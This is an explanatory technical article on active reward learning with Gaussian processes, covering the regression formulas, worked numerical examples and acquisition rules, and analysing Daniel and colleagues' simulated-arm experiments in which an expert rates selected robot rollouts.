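# Active reward learning from expert ratings: choosing which trajectories to ask about by Gaussian-process variance

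## How a Gaussian process predicts ratings and measures its own uncertainty

Active reward learning is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. In active reward learning, a person rates some of the agent's attempts, a statistical model learns from those ratings to predict the rest, and the agent trains on the predictions. The technique is called "active" because the program chooses which attempts the person rates, often those whose ratings it can predict least well. A Gaussian process, a tool from Bayesian statistics, suits the job because it measures the uncertainty of each predicted rating. Researchers have applied the technique to robot arms and hands, telephone dialogue systems and, more recently, the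 reward models used to train language models. Because the expert's time is scarce, the technique is worthwhile only if the ratings it requests improve the predictions more than the same number of ratings of randomly chosen attempts.

### Why learn a reward from ratings

For some tasks, it is easier to judge how well a robot did than to write a reward function. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of robot grasping. Engineers have devised many measures of grasp stability, but the resulting grasps are still worse than those a robot learns when a person physically guides its hand. Hand-written rewards can also produce unwanted behaviour. Demonstrations avoid the need for a hand-written reward, but they require a demonstrator who has mastered the task. Some skills, such as throwing a basketball, are hard to demonstrate through a robot, but it is much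 easier to tell a good throw from a bad one.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its behaviour, and training improves that rule. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at the task, together with the record of what happened in it. Because the full record is unwieldy, the designer computes from it a short list of numerical features, called the outcome o, such as how near the hand came to its target or how much energy the movement used. The expert watches a rollout and gives it a numerical rating R. The reward model is a function fitted to the outcomes and ratings collected so far, and it predicts the ratings of rollouts that the expert has not seen.

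Daniel and colleagues accept that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one, but they use numerical ratings because each comparison yields only one bit of information. They cite a review by the psychologist Miller, who estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one dimension, enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels. A rating can therefore carry more information than a comparison. However, earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal, and by Cakmak and Thomaz, had found considerable noise in people's ratings of actions, which is the main reason for making the reward model probabilistic.

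The policy and reward model have to be trained together, with ratings collected as the agent's behaviour changes rather than all at the start. An untrained policy produces mostly poor rollouts, and ratings of poor rollouts alone give the reward model no basis for distinguishing a good rollout from an excellent one. In the 2014 design, the algorithm that improves the policy uses the reward model's expected rating, and a separate component uses the model's uncertainty to decide whether to ask the expert for a rating.

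### The prior, the kernel and the noise

The usual reference for this material is the chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). The textbook defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In reward learning, there is one random variable for each possible outcome o, the true reward f(o) that the expert has in mind for it. The process is therefore a probability distribution over whole reward functions, and observations narrow that distribution.

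Two ingredients fix the distribution before any rating arrives. One is a mean function, which practitioners usually set to zero everywhere. The other is the kernel, k(o, o′), which gives the covariance between the rewards of two outcomes. Daniel and colleagues use the squared-exponential kernel, the most common choice:

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp( −‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁² )

Here ‖o − o′‖ is the distance between the two outcomes. The height θ₀ is the standard deviation of the reward before any ratings, so θ₀² is the prior variance. The length scale θ₁ is roughly how far apart two outcomes must be before their rewards can differ much under this prior. If they are several length scales apart, the reward of one gives practically no information about the reward of the other.

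The expert's rating is the true reward plus an error:

R = f(o) + η,  with η drawn from a Gaussian of mean zero and variance β

The rating noise β covers everything that would make the same expert give a different number to the same outcome on another occasion.

Suppose now that the expert has rated n outcomes. Write **R** for the column of their ratings, K for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values among the rated outcomes with β added to each diagonal entry, and **k** for the column of kernel values between a new outcome o and each rated one. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the ratings gives a Gaussian for the reward of the new outcome, with mean and variance

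μ(o) = **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **R**

σ²(o) = k(o, o) − **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **k**

The posterior mean μ(o) is a weighted sum of the ratings. The column **k** gives more weight to ratings of outcomes similar to o. The inverse matrix K⁻¹ corrects for redundancy, since two ratings of nearly identical outcomes contain less information than two ratings of different ones. The β on the diagonal of K limits how much any single rating can change the prediction. In the posterior variance σ²(o), the term k(o, o) is the uncertainty before any ratings, which equals θ₀² for this kernel, and the subtracted term is the amount by which the ratings reduce that uncertainty.

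Both formulas are exact. The slowest step is factorising K, which takes time that grows with the cube of n. This is slow with tens of thousands of data points, but takes negligible time with the few dozen ratings one person is willing to give.

### A worked example with two ratings

Let the outcome be a single number, let the height and the length scale both be 1, and let β be 0.1. The expert has rated outcome 0 at 0.2 and outcome 1 at 0.8. The kernel value between the two is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, so K has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it. Its determinant is 1.21 − 0.368 = 0.842, and its inverse has 1.306 on the diagonal and −0.720 off it. Multiplying the inverse by the ratings gives the weights −0.315 and 0.901, and the predicted reward of any outcome follows:

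μ(o) = −0.315 k(0, o) + 0.901 k(1, o)

For outcome 2, the kernel values are exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, which give a mean of −0.043 + 0.546 ≈ 0.50. The variance is 1 − 0.386 = 0.614, so the standard deviation is 0.78. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Outcome o | k(0, o) | k(1, o) | Mean μ(o) | Variance σ²(o) | σ(o) | √(σ²(o) + β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rated 0.2) | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.23 | 0.087 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
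| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.52 | 0.087 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 (rated 0.8) | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.71 | 0.087 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.50 | 0.614 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.12 | 0.978 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Outcomes 0.5 and 2 have nearly the same expected reward, 0.52 and 0.50, so an algorithm that used only the mean would treat them as equally good. But outcome 2 has a σ more than two and a half times as large, because it is a full length scale beyond the nearest rating, while outcome 0.5 lies between two rated neighbours.

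The predicted reward for outcome 3 is only 0.12 because the two ratings are too far away to affect it much, so the prediction falls back towards the prior mean of zero. There is no evidence in the data that outcome 3 is bad. If zero is a poor rating, using a zero prior mean amounts to assuming that unfamiliar behaviour is poor, and a policy trained on μ alone would tend to avoid it. Rasmussen and Williams note that the mean function need not be zero.

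The last row also shows why σ can serve as a confidence signal. σ is small where the expert has rated something similar, and it rises back to its prior value, here 1, as the distance from rated outcomes grows. *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Broderick, 2026) gives a handful of length scales as the distance at which a squared-exponential model reverts to its prior. In this example, σ reaches 0.99 at two length scales. A program can compute the mean and σ for every unrated rollout and pass both to a rule that selects the next question.

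### Uncertainty that ratings remove, and noise that they do not

The last two columns of the table show different kinds of uncertainty. The posterior standard deviation σ(o) measures how uncertain the model is about the true reward of an outcome. Adding β to the posterior variance σ²(o) gives the predictive variance, which measures the expected spread of the next rating and includes the expert's inconsistency.

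The posterior variance and the predictive variance behave differently as ratings accumulate. If the expert rates only one outcome, n times, and the height is 1, the posterior variance is β/(n + β). For β = 0.1 that is 0.091 after one rating and 0.0099 after ten, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The predictive variance falls from 0.191 to 0.110 and can never go below 0.1. Further ratings of that outcome would vary as much as before but add almost no information. A program that treated scatter in the ratings as a lack of knowledge would keep asking about the outcomes that the expert rates least consistently.

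Papers on reward learning do not always distinguish posterior variance from predictive variance. The variance formula in a 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues omits β and so gives the posterior variance. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, a longer 2015 paper by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, adds β to the formula under the same symbol, which gives the predictive variance. If the program only ranks outcomes by variance, the change makes no difference, because it adds the same constant to every outcome's variance. It matters when the program compares the variance with a fixed threshold or with β itself, because the posterior variance can fall far below β, while the predictive variance is always at least β.

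### A surprising rating does not raise the variance

The formula for σ²(o) contains the rated outcomes, through **k** and K, as well as the kernel settings and β, but not the ratings **R**. Rasmussen and Williams point this out as a general property of the Gaussian distribution.

The effect of a question on the variance is known before the expert answers it, which makes planning possible. In the example, a rating of outcome 2 would reduce σ(2) from 0.78 to 0.29 and σ(3) from 0.99 to 0.78, whatever number the expert gave. Another rating in the middle, at outcome 0.5, would reduce σ(2) only to 0.77. A program can compute these figures for every candidate, or for a whole batch of candidates, without any new answers.

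The drawback is that the variance does not increase when a rating contradicts the model. Suppose that the expert means to enter 0.8 for outcome 1 but drops the decimal point and enters 8. The prior standard deviation of any reward is 1, so a rating of 8 should cast doubt on the rating or on the model. The predicted reward at outcome 0.5 rises from 0.52 to 4.24, but σ(0.5) stays at 0.30. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call this property "somewhat disappointing".

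The proposed remedy is to put a probability distribution on the kernel, which gives a process with heavier tails than the Gaussian. For a given kernel, the formula for the mean stays the same, but the variance is multiplied by (ν + S − 2)/(ν + n − 2). Here ν controls the heaviness of the tails, n is the number of ratings, and S = **R**ᵀK⁻¹**R** measures how far the ratings as a whole depart from what the prior predicts. S equals n on average, and the variance grows when S is above n and shrinks when it is below. With ν = 5, the original ratings of 0.2 and 0.8 have an S of 0.66 and a factor of 0.73, which lowers σ(0.5) from 0.30 to 0.25. The mistyped 8 raises S to 81 and the factor to 16.9, so σ(0.5) becomes 1.21. This increase shows that something is wrong, but not where, because the factor is the same for every outcome. A rule that asks about the outcome with the largest variance would therefore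 ask the same question as before.

In ordinary Gaussian-process practice surprise gets in by another route, the refitting of the kernel settings. The standard method chooses the height, the length scale and the noise that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed ratings under the model:

log p(**R**) = −½ **R**ᵀK⁻¹**R** − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen's lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022) interprets the log marginal likelihood as a balance between fit to the data and a penalty on complexity. The term containing the ratings favours settings under which those ratings are unsurprising, and the log-determinant penalises settings that would fit almost any ratings. If refitting in the example can only multiply the prior variance and the noise variance by a common factor, the best factor is S/n. After the mistyped rating, this factor is about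 41, and σ(0.5) rises from 0.30 to 1.88.

Daniel and colleagues' algorithm refits its settings after each round of questions, so a surprising answer does change the variance, but only after the refit. The new settings may be unreliable when they are based on a handful of ratings. With only two data points, as here, we cannot tell a mistyped number from a reward that really does vary that much.

### What the variance takes for granted

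σ measures ignorance about the expert's opinion only if the model's assumptions about the features, the kernel and the noise are correct.

Daniel and colleagues assume that a designer has already supplied suitable features, as hand-written rewards also require, and leave the problem of finding them outside the scope of their work. Yet the variance depends entirely on these features. For example, if a robot carries a cup of coffee and the outcome records the distance to the table and the energy used but not whether any coffee spilled, a clean delivery and a messy one can have identical outcomes. Once the expert has rated the clean one, the variance for the messy one is just as small, so no rule based on variance will select it for a question. If the expert does rate both, the model has no feature to explain the difference between the ratings and can only attribute it to noise.

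Too many features cause the opposite problem. If two outcomes differ by one length scale in a single feature, the kernel value between them is 0.61. If they differ by that much in each of ten features, it is 0.007, and a rating of one has almost no effect on the uncertainty about the other. Broderick warns that in high dimensions every point is far from every other. Since a Gaussian process reverts to its prior far from its data, σ is then close to its maximum nearly everywhere and does little to distinguish candidates. The usual remedy is to give each feature its own length scale and estimate them all from the ratings, which is called automatic relevance determination. A feature that does not affect the ratings then gets a very long length scale and has almost no effect on the distance. Daniel and colleagues rely on this in their 2015 paper so that they can use simple features, but each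 added length scale must be estimated from the same few ratings.

The length scale matters just as much when there is only one feature. With the two ratings of the example, shortening the length scale from 1 to 0.3 raises σ(0.5) from 0.30 to 0.94, almost as if nobody had rated anything nearby. Lengthening it to 3 lowers σ(3) from 0.99 to 0.63, although nobody has rated anything near outcome 3. A wrong length scale also distorts the noise estimate, as Rasmussen and Williams show. They drew data from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and fitted the other settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, and the function swung sharply between two differing observations at almost the same place. With a length scale of 3, the noise rose to 0.89, and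 the model attributed most of the variation to it. For an expert's ratings, too short a length scale would lead to many unnecessary questions, and too long a length scale would make real differences in quality look like inconsistency by the expert. When they fitted the length scale as well, the marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings, which is some reassurance where there are enough data to fit them.

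The whole confidence signal depends on uncertainty returning to its prior value far from the data, but even this is a feature of this kernel, not of Gaussian processes in general. In a Bayesian linear model, which is also a Gaussian process, uncertainty keeps growing with the size of the input. A model built from a fixed set of bump-shaped functions, each fading to zero, fails more dangerously. Its prior variance is close to zero beyond the last bump, so its predictions show almost no uncertainty where it has no information.

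The remaining assumption is the noise model, which is possibly the weakest for human raters. It treats rating errors as Gaussian, independent of one another and with the same variance for every outcome. Mistyped ratings do not produce Gaussian errors. *Gaussian process regression with Student-t likelihood* replaces the Gaussian error with a heavy-tailed one, which reduces the influence of outliers, but the mean and variance must then be approximated because they no longer have exact formulas. Labels such as "success" and "failure" do not fit the Gaussian error model either and require a variant called Gaussian-process classification.

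An expert may rate outright failures consistently but middling attempts erratically. A single β then overstates the noise for the failures and understates it for the rest. Errors that are not independent are a worse problem. If an expert grows stricter during an afternoon, the late ratings all err in the same direction, and averaging them does not cancel the error. The posterior variance still shrinks with each rating, even though the predicted rating is now lower than the one the expert would have given that morning.

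## A simulated reaching arm: four acquisition rules compared

A mean and a σ for every rollout are not enough to decide which rollout the expert should rate next, or whether another rating is worth the expert's time. At the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2014, Daniel and colleagues presented an algorithm that makes both decisions. They tested it mainly on a simulated robot arm, with four acquisition rules. Each rule is a formula that scores the candidate rollouts, and the expert sees the one with the highest score.

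### One round of the algorithm

The policy starts as a Gaussian distribution over the robot's controller settings, centred on a random point, and the Gaussian process starts with no ratings. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of controller settings from the policy, and the robot executes each of them once. The program computes the outcome of each rollout.
2. The Gaussian process predicts a reward for each outcome. The prediction is the posterior mean μ(o).
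3. The program updates the policy, using the predicted rewards as if they were real ones.
4. The acquisition rule scores the past rollouts, including those that the expert has already rated, and nominates the one with the highest score.
5. If the expert has already rated the nominee, the round ends. It also ends if σ for the nominee is too small compared with the rating noise.
6. Otherwise the robot repeats the nominated rollout in front of the expert, who rates it. The program adds the rating to the Gaussian process and goes back to step 4.

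After the last question in a round, the program refits the kernel settings and the noise and starts the next round. Daniel and colleagues give this order in their pseudocode, but their running text puts the questions before the policy update. With the pseudocode's order, a new rating affects the policy one round later.

For step 3 they use relative entropy policy search (REPS), an existing method for improving a robot's policy. The program subtracts from each predicted reward a baseline V(s), roughly the reward to expect in the starting situation s, and gives the rollout a weight proportional to

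exp( (μ(o) − V(s)) / η )

The program then fits a new Gaussian to the controller settings, using the rollouts' weights. The temperature η controls how strongly the best rollouts dominate. With η = 100, a rollout whose predicted reward is 100 points higher than another's counts 2.7 times as much. The designer sets a limit ε on how far the new policy may move from the old one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The program then computes the η that keeps the policy within this limit.

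The limit also matters for the reward model, because its predictions are reliable only near rated outcomes. Small policy steps keep new behaviour close to those outcomes, so ratings from earlier rounds remain useful.

The policy update ignores σ altogether, so uncertainty can affect the policy only through the questions it leads to.

### Why the expert rates only past rollouts

All four acquisition rules come from Bayesian optimisation. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) describes it as a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. A program fits a Gaussian process to the evaluations made so far, finds the input with the highest acquisition score, evaluates the function there and repeats.

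One could apply this directly to a robot. The inputs would be the controller settings, the acquisition rule would choose each trial, and the expert would rate every trial, because the rating is the evaluation. In the 2014 algorithm, policy search decides which trials the robot makes, and the acquisition rule decides which of those the expert rates, so the robot can practise without anyone watching.

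The Gaussian process in the 2014 algorithm predicts reward from outcomes, not from controller settings. A program could easily compute which conceivable outcome has the highest acquisition score, but the settings that produce that outcome would be unknown and might not exist. If the features were the distance to a target and the energy used, for example, the highest score might belong to touching the target with no energy. A learned model of how settings lead to outcomes would solve part of this problem, but Daniel and colleagues argue in their 2015 paper that learning one would usually take far more rollouts. They therefore take candidates only from rollouts the robot has already produced.

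In a finite candidate pool, the highest-scoring rollout is often one that the expert has already rated. This would almost never happen if every outcome were available, because a point right next to a rated one would usually have a slightly larger variance and a higher score. The algorithm uses the repeat as a useful signal to stop, rather than skipping the rated rollout and asking about the next best. Daniel and colleagues call this practice sparse sampling.

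For arm experiments in the 2015 paper, Daniel and colleagues limited the pool to the latest batch of rollouts instead of using the full history. Earlier batches may contain behaviour that the policy no longer produces, and a better reward model for that behaviour does not improve the policy.

### Four rules for nominating a rollout

Three of the rules either compare candidates with the best outcome found so far or add a bonus for uncertainty, and the fourth mixes the other three. Let μ⁺ be the highest posterior mean among the rated outcomes, and let ξ ≥ 0 be a margin the designer chooses. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

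**Probability of improvement (PI)** is the probability that the true reward of a candidate exceeds the best so far by at least ξ:

PI(o) = Φ(M),  with M = (μ(o) − μ⁺ − ξ) / σ(o)

With ξ = 0, this rule selects a near-certain gain of almost nothing over a smaller chance of a large gain. A positive margin corrects this, but the result then depends heavily on the margin's size. Brochu and colleagues quote Jones, who found the rule's performance impressive but "extremely sensitive to the choice of the target". They also see a use for the margin when people judge the results, since it can represent the smallest difference a person can notice.

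**Expected improvement (EI)** also takes the size of the gain into account. It is the average of max(0, f(o) − μ⁺ − ξ) over the model's uncertainty about f(o), which works out as

EI(o) = (μ(o) − μ⁺ − ξ) Φ(M) + σ(o) φ(M)

**Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

UCB(o) = μ(o) + κ σ(o)

With κ = 0 the rule picks the highest mean, and as κ grows it approaches the maximum-variance rule. Daniel and colleagues use a version called GP-UCB, in which κ grows with the number of ratings n:

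κ = √(ν γₙ),  with γₙ = 2 log( n^(d/2+2) π² / 3δ )

Here d is the number of features and δ is between 0 and 1. Srinivas and colleagues had proved that, for ν = 1 and sufficiently smooth kernels, the average regret per trial of a Bayesian optimiser using this schedule tends to zero with high probability. The resulting weights are large. With five features, ν = 1 and δ = 0.1, κ is 5.3 after ten ratings and 7.0 after a hundred.

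**Hedge** chooses among the other rules at random, with probabilities that depend on their record. Each rule j has a gain gⱼ, which starts at zero, and the program follows rule j with probability

p(j) = exp(η gⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(η gᵢ)

This η is also a temperature, unrelated to the one in REPS. The method comes from *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* (Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas, 2010). In their version, each rule selects a candidate, the program evaluates one of these candidates, and then it adds the updated posterior mean of each rule's candidate to that rule's gain. In the version Daniel and colleagues describe, only the chosen rule's gain changes.

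Papers also define the best outcome so far differently. Daniel and colleagues write f(o\*), where o\* is the best sample in the training set. When ratings are noisy, the highest rating may be partly due to random error, which makes it an unreliable baseline for measuring improvement. Brochu and colleagues therefore recommend the highest posterior mean, which is the μ⁺ used above.

### The rules applied to the two-rating example

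In the earlier worked example, the expert had rated outcome 0 at 0.2 and outcome 1 at 0.8, with a rating noise β of 0.1. The highest posterior mean among the rated outcomes is 0.71, at outcome 1. With ξ = 0.01, which Daniel and colleagues give as the suggested value for EI, and κ = 2, the scores are:

| Outcome o | μ(o) | σ(o) | PI | EI | UCB (κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
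| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 2.10 |
| 1 (already rated) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 1.30 |

Of the three unrated outcomes, 0.5 has the highest predicted mean. PI and EI both pick 2, which has almost the same mean and a much higher variance. The maximum-variance rule picks 3, and so does UCB, by a narrow margin. UCB would pick 2 if κ were between about 0.03 and 1.9, and 0.5 if κ were lower. The GP-UCB schedule sets κ above 1.9 from the start, so at its recommended settings it selects much as the maximum-variance rule does.

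The 2014 algorithm also includes the rated outcomes in the pool, which changes the selections. PI is now highest for outcome 1, at 0.49, because a known good outcome has nearly an even chance of being slightly better than its own estimate. The expert has already rated outcome 1, so the round ends without a question. EI is still highest for outcome 2. If the expert's rating matches the prediction exactly, the means stay the same, σ(2) shrinks, and outcome 1 then has the highest EI, so the round ends after one question. UCB with κ = 2 selects outcome 3, then outcome 2, then outcome 1, so the round ends after two questions.

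Jones's warning about the target also applies here. For margins ξ below about 0.12, PI nominates outcome 1 and stops. For margins between 0.12 and 1.26 it selects outcome 2 for rating, and for larger margins it selects outcome 3. The margin also needs to match the rating scale. Brochu and colleagues report that a margin of 0.01, scaled by the variance of the function where necessary, worked well for EI in almost all of Lizotte's experiments. On a scale that runs to 1,000, an unscaled margin of 0.01 is practically zero.

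The two versions of Hedge can also move a rule's probability in opposite directions. Suppose that the three rules choose among the unrated outcomes, that η is 1, and that Hedge draws UCB first. The expert rates UCB's nominee, outcome 3, at exactly the predicted 0.12. In the original version, PI and EI each gain 0.50 for having nominated outcome 2, and UCB gains 0.12, so the probability of following UCB next time falls from 33% to 25%. In the 2014 version, only UCB gains, and its probability rises to 36%, although its nominee had the lowest predicted reward of the three outcomes. With rewards in the hundreds and η still at 1, Hedge would follow the first rule it drew in practically every later draw. Brochu and colleagues discuss a variant called Exp3 for cases where only the chosen rule gets a result. It divides each gain by the probability of the choice and keeps some uniform random selection,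 so that an early lead does not determine all later choices.

### The uncertainty threshold and its inconsistent versions

Even an unrated nominee may not be worth a question. Late in training, when the reward model is already good, one rollout may come out slightly ahead of another only because of noise in the ratings. The algorithm therefore asks only if

σ(o) / √β > λ

where √β is the standard deviation of the expert's ratings around the true reward. The designer sets λ. A larger value means fewer questions and a less accurate reward model.

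The running text of the 2014 paper gives this test, but the pseudocode divides by β instead of √β, which makes the test depend on the units. If the expert used a scale ten times as large, σ would be ten times as large and β a hundred times as large, so σ/β would fall to a tenth while σ/√β stayed the same. In the arm experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of 20, so β is 400. With λ = 3, the pseudocode would require σ to exceed 1,200, although the highest possible reward is 1,000, unless the software rescaled the ratings first. The version with β is probably a slip. It reappears in the 2015 paper and in Christian Daniel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Human Ratings* (2016), although the running text of both has √β.

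A less obvious discrepancy lies in σ itself. Its square is the posterior variance in the 2014 formula but the predictive variance in the 2015 paper and the thesis. If the program puts the predictive variance into the test, the condition becomes

(σ²(o) + β) / β > λ²,  or  σ²(o) / β > λ² − 1

where σ² is again the posterior variance. The same λ then has a different meaning:

| λ | Posterior variance needed for a question, 2014 formula | Posterior variance needed with β added |
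|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | more than 1.21 β | more than 0.21 β |
| 1.3 | more than 1.69 β | more than 0.69 β |
| 1.5 | more than 2.25 β | more than 1.25 β |
| 3 | more than 9 β | more than 8 β |

The variance required to ask a question is similar under both formulas at λ = 3, but differs almost sixfold at λ = 1.1. One rating of an outcome always brings its posterior variance below β, so under the 2014 formula any λ of 1 or more rules out a second question about a practically identical rollout. With β added, λ = 1.1 can permit up to five questions in total about practically identical rollouts, λ = 1.3 permits two, and λ = 1.5 permits one. In the worked example, outcome 0.5 has a ratio of 0.93 under the 2014 formula and 1.37 with β added, so at λ = 1.1 the program would ask about it only with β added.

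There are some hints that the software used the predictive variance all along. Daniel and colleagues explain a λ greater than 1 as a requirement to improve on the observation noise, and all the values they report are above 1. This makes sense if the variance includes β, because the ratio then never falls below 1 and a λ of 1 would filter out nothing. With the posterior variance, values below 1 would also be meaningful. Reusing a published λ therefore requires knowing which variance it belongs to.

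### The arm and its programmed expert

The simulated robot is a five-link arm that moves in a plane and has rotary joints between its links. It has to move its tip to a target position. The controller uses dynamic movement primitives, a standard way to describe a smooth movement with a set of adjustable weights. Each joint has 20 weights, so the policy has 100 learnable parameters.

Daniel and colleagues chose a task whose reward function is easy to write, so that they could check the results. The true reward is 1,000 minus 100 times the distance between the end of the arm and the target. They replaced the human expert with a program that returns this reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to a distance error of 0.2 units. They could then run each setting ten times without needing a person to rate the trajectories.

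They also made the reward harder to learn than necessary by describing the outcome with five joint features instead of the position of the arm's end. With that position, the Gaussian process would have had to learn little more than a distance. With the joint features, it also has to learn how the joints determine where the end of the arm is. Quite different joint positions can place the end at the same point, and a small change in the first joint moves everything beyond it. Even so, five features are far fewer than the 100 controller parameters.

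The programmed expert's errors are independent and Gaussian, as the Gaussian process assumes, but a human rater's errors may not be. Daniel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a person, who gave ratings by setting the level of a vertical bar on a screen. The rewards and the numbers of questions developed similarly to those with the programmed expert.

### What the four rules cost and earned

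The baseline was REPS with a rating from the programmed expert for every rollout. The four acquisition rules reached similar final rewards but differed considerably in the number of questions. GP-UCB required by far the most questions. PI required the fewest and had the lowest final reward of the four. Daniel and colleagues plot these results over more than 800 rollouts, and the axis for the number of questions ends at 150, so even with GP-UCB the expert rated only a minority of the rollouts. They then used PI as their standard rule because asking fewer questions seemed worth the small loss in reward.

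PI and GP-UCB come in the same order as in the worked example. PI often selects a rollout that the expert has already rated, which ends the round. GP-UCB puts a large weight on σ, so an unrated rollout nearly always scores higher than the rated ones, and only the threshold can end the round.

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the same rules rank differently. Brochu and colleagues compared them on three standard test functions with two, three and six inputs, repeating each experiment 25 times. GP-UCB was the best single rule, and Hedge with nine differently tuned rules beat every single rule at almost every stage. A Bayesian optimiser makes one evaluation per step however much its rule explores, but in active reward learning the rule also affects how many questions the expert has to answer, which made a greedy rule attractive on the arm.

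The threshold λ also had a strong effect. The final reward was stable for λ up to 1.3 and had begun to fall at λ = 2. At λ = 1.5 the loss was moderate, and the program asked about half as many questions as at 1.3. Changing λ by an order of magnitude made the arm fail to learn the task. The halving of questions between 1.3 and 1.5 is about what one would expect if the program added β to the variance, since the number of questions permitted about near-identical rollouts would drop from two to one. But real rollouts are not exact copies, so this is weak evidence that the program used this formula.

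Daniel and colleagues tested the other stopping rule, sparse sampling, by running PI with and without it. When PI stopped at a nominee that the expert had already rated, it needed considerably fewer questions than when it moved on to the next best candidate, and the final reward was equally good. The result in the 2015 paper was slightly less favourable. When they removed both sparse sampling and the restriction to the latest batch, PI performed better than before but asked almost twice as many questions. Between the two experiments they also raised λ from 1.1 to 1.5, which should have reduced the number of questions, so the two restrictions probably saved more than the comparison suggests. In the same paper they introduced expected policy divergence, which estimates how much a rating would change the policy and does not need these restrictions.

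### Against direct Bayesian optimisation and learning from demonstrations

Daniel and colleagues also compared active reward learning with Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the 100 controller parameters, using PI for both. After 50 ratings, Bayesian optimisation had not found a good solution, and active reward learning was significantly better (p < 0.05).

This is unsurprising, since σ distinguishes candidates poorly when there are many inputs. The comparison is also per rating, not per rollout. After 50 ratings the Bayesian optimiser had made 50 trials, while the active learner had made many more trials that nobody rated. This is fair if ratings are hard to obtain and rollouts are easy to run, as in a simulation. On a real robot, where each rollout takes time and causes wear, the advantage would be smaller. In either case, the experiment supports using policy search with a reward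 model based on a few features. It gives no evidence about the acquisition rule, since both methods used the same one.

Daniel and colleagues also compared active reward learning with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of the task. They used a simpler problem with 20 parameters, in which a movement has to pass through one or two given points, called via points. The demonstrations were imperfect but passed within 0.1 units of the via points. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best policy's reward after a given number of interactions with the expert.

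| Task and method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One via point, ratings | 995.2 ± 2.5 | 999.2 ± 0.3 | 999.2 ± 0.3 |
| One via point, demonstrations | 983 ± 3.3 | 977.3 ± 6.3 | 984 ± 3.0 |
| Two via points, ratings | 970.7 ± 13.1 | 998 ± 1.1 | 999.1 ± 0.2 |
| Two via points, demonstrations | 994.1 ± 1.9 | 996 ± 0.5 | 996 ± 0.6 |

Ratings did better than demonstrations in five of the six cases. Demonstrations were clearly ahead on the harder task with only five interactions, plausibly because even an imperfect demonstration shows the robot roughly where to go, whereas five ratings of poor movements give little information about what a good one looks like. Further demonstrations brought almost no improvement, perhaps because they repeated the same imperfections, while further ratings continued to help until the reward was almost 1,000. However, the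 two methods require different amounts of work per interaction, since a rating is one number and a demonstration is a complete movement by someone who can perform the task.

On the task with one via point, Daniel and colleagues also replaced REPS with a Bayesian policy gradient method, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate the direction in which to change the policy. The robot learned the task with either method, and the plots show no more than 12 questions over 1,000 rollouts. The reward model does not seem to depend on a particular method of improving the policy.

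### No comparison with random questions

The arm experiment shows that a policy can learn almost as well from a modest number of ratings as from a rating for every rollout. It does not show that the acquisition rules chose well which rollouts to ask about, because Daniel and colleagues did not include a learner that asked about randomly chosen rollouts. The curve labelled "random sampling" in the 2015 paper is named for a way of simulating the expert's possible answers when computing expected policy divergence, and the rollouts for that curve were not chosen at random.

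Much of the saving could come from the Gaussian process alone. With a few dozen ratings, it can predict the reward of hundreds of similar rollouts, even if the rated rollouts were chosen at random. It also averages out some of the expert's noise, whereas the baseline passes each noisy rating directly to the policy update. When the pool contains only the latest batch, all the candidates come from the same policy and may be so similar that it hardly matters which ones the expert rates. But random questions could waste ratings on near-duplicates and miss the rare rollout that is much better than the rest. We cannot tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

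The comparison among the four rules does not fill the gap either. Each rule determined both which rollouts the expert rated and how many, and none was the pure maximum-variance rule. PI's final reward might have been slightly lower because it chose less informative rollouts than GP-UCB, or only because it chose fewer. Separating these explanations would require giving every rule, including random choice, the same number of ratings from the same pool.

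## A robot hand that learned to grasp from a few expert ratings

On the simulated arm, a formula gave the true reward, so Daniel and colleagues could check what the robot had learned. Nobody has such a formula for a good grasp, so in the same 2014 paper they tried active reward learning on a real robot hand, with a person giving every rating.

### Three trials with a cardboard box

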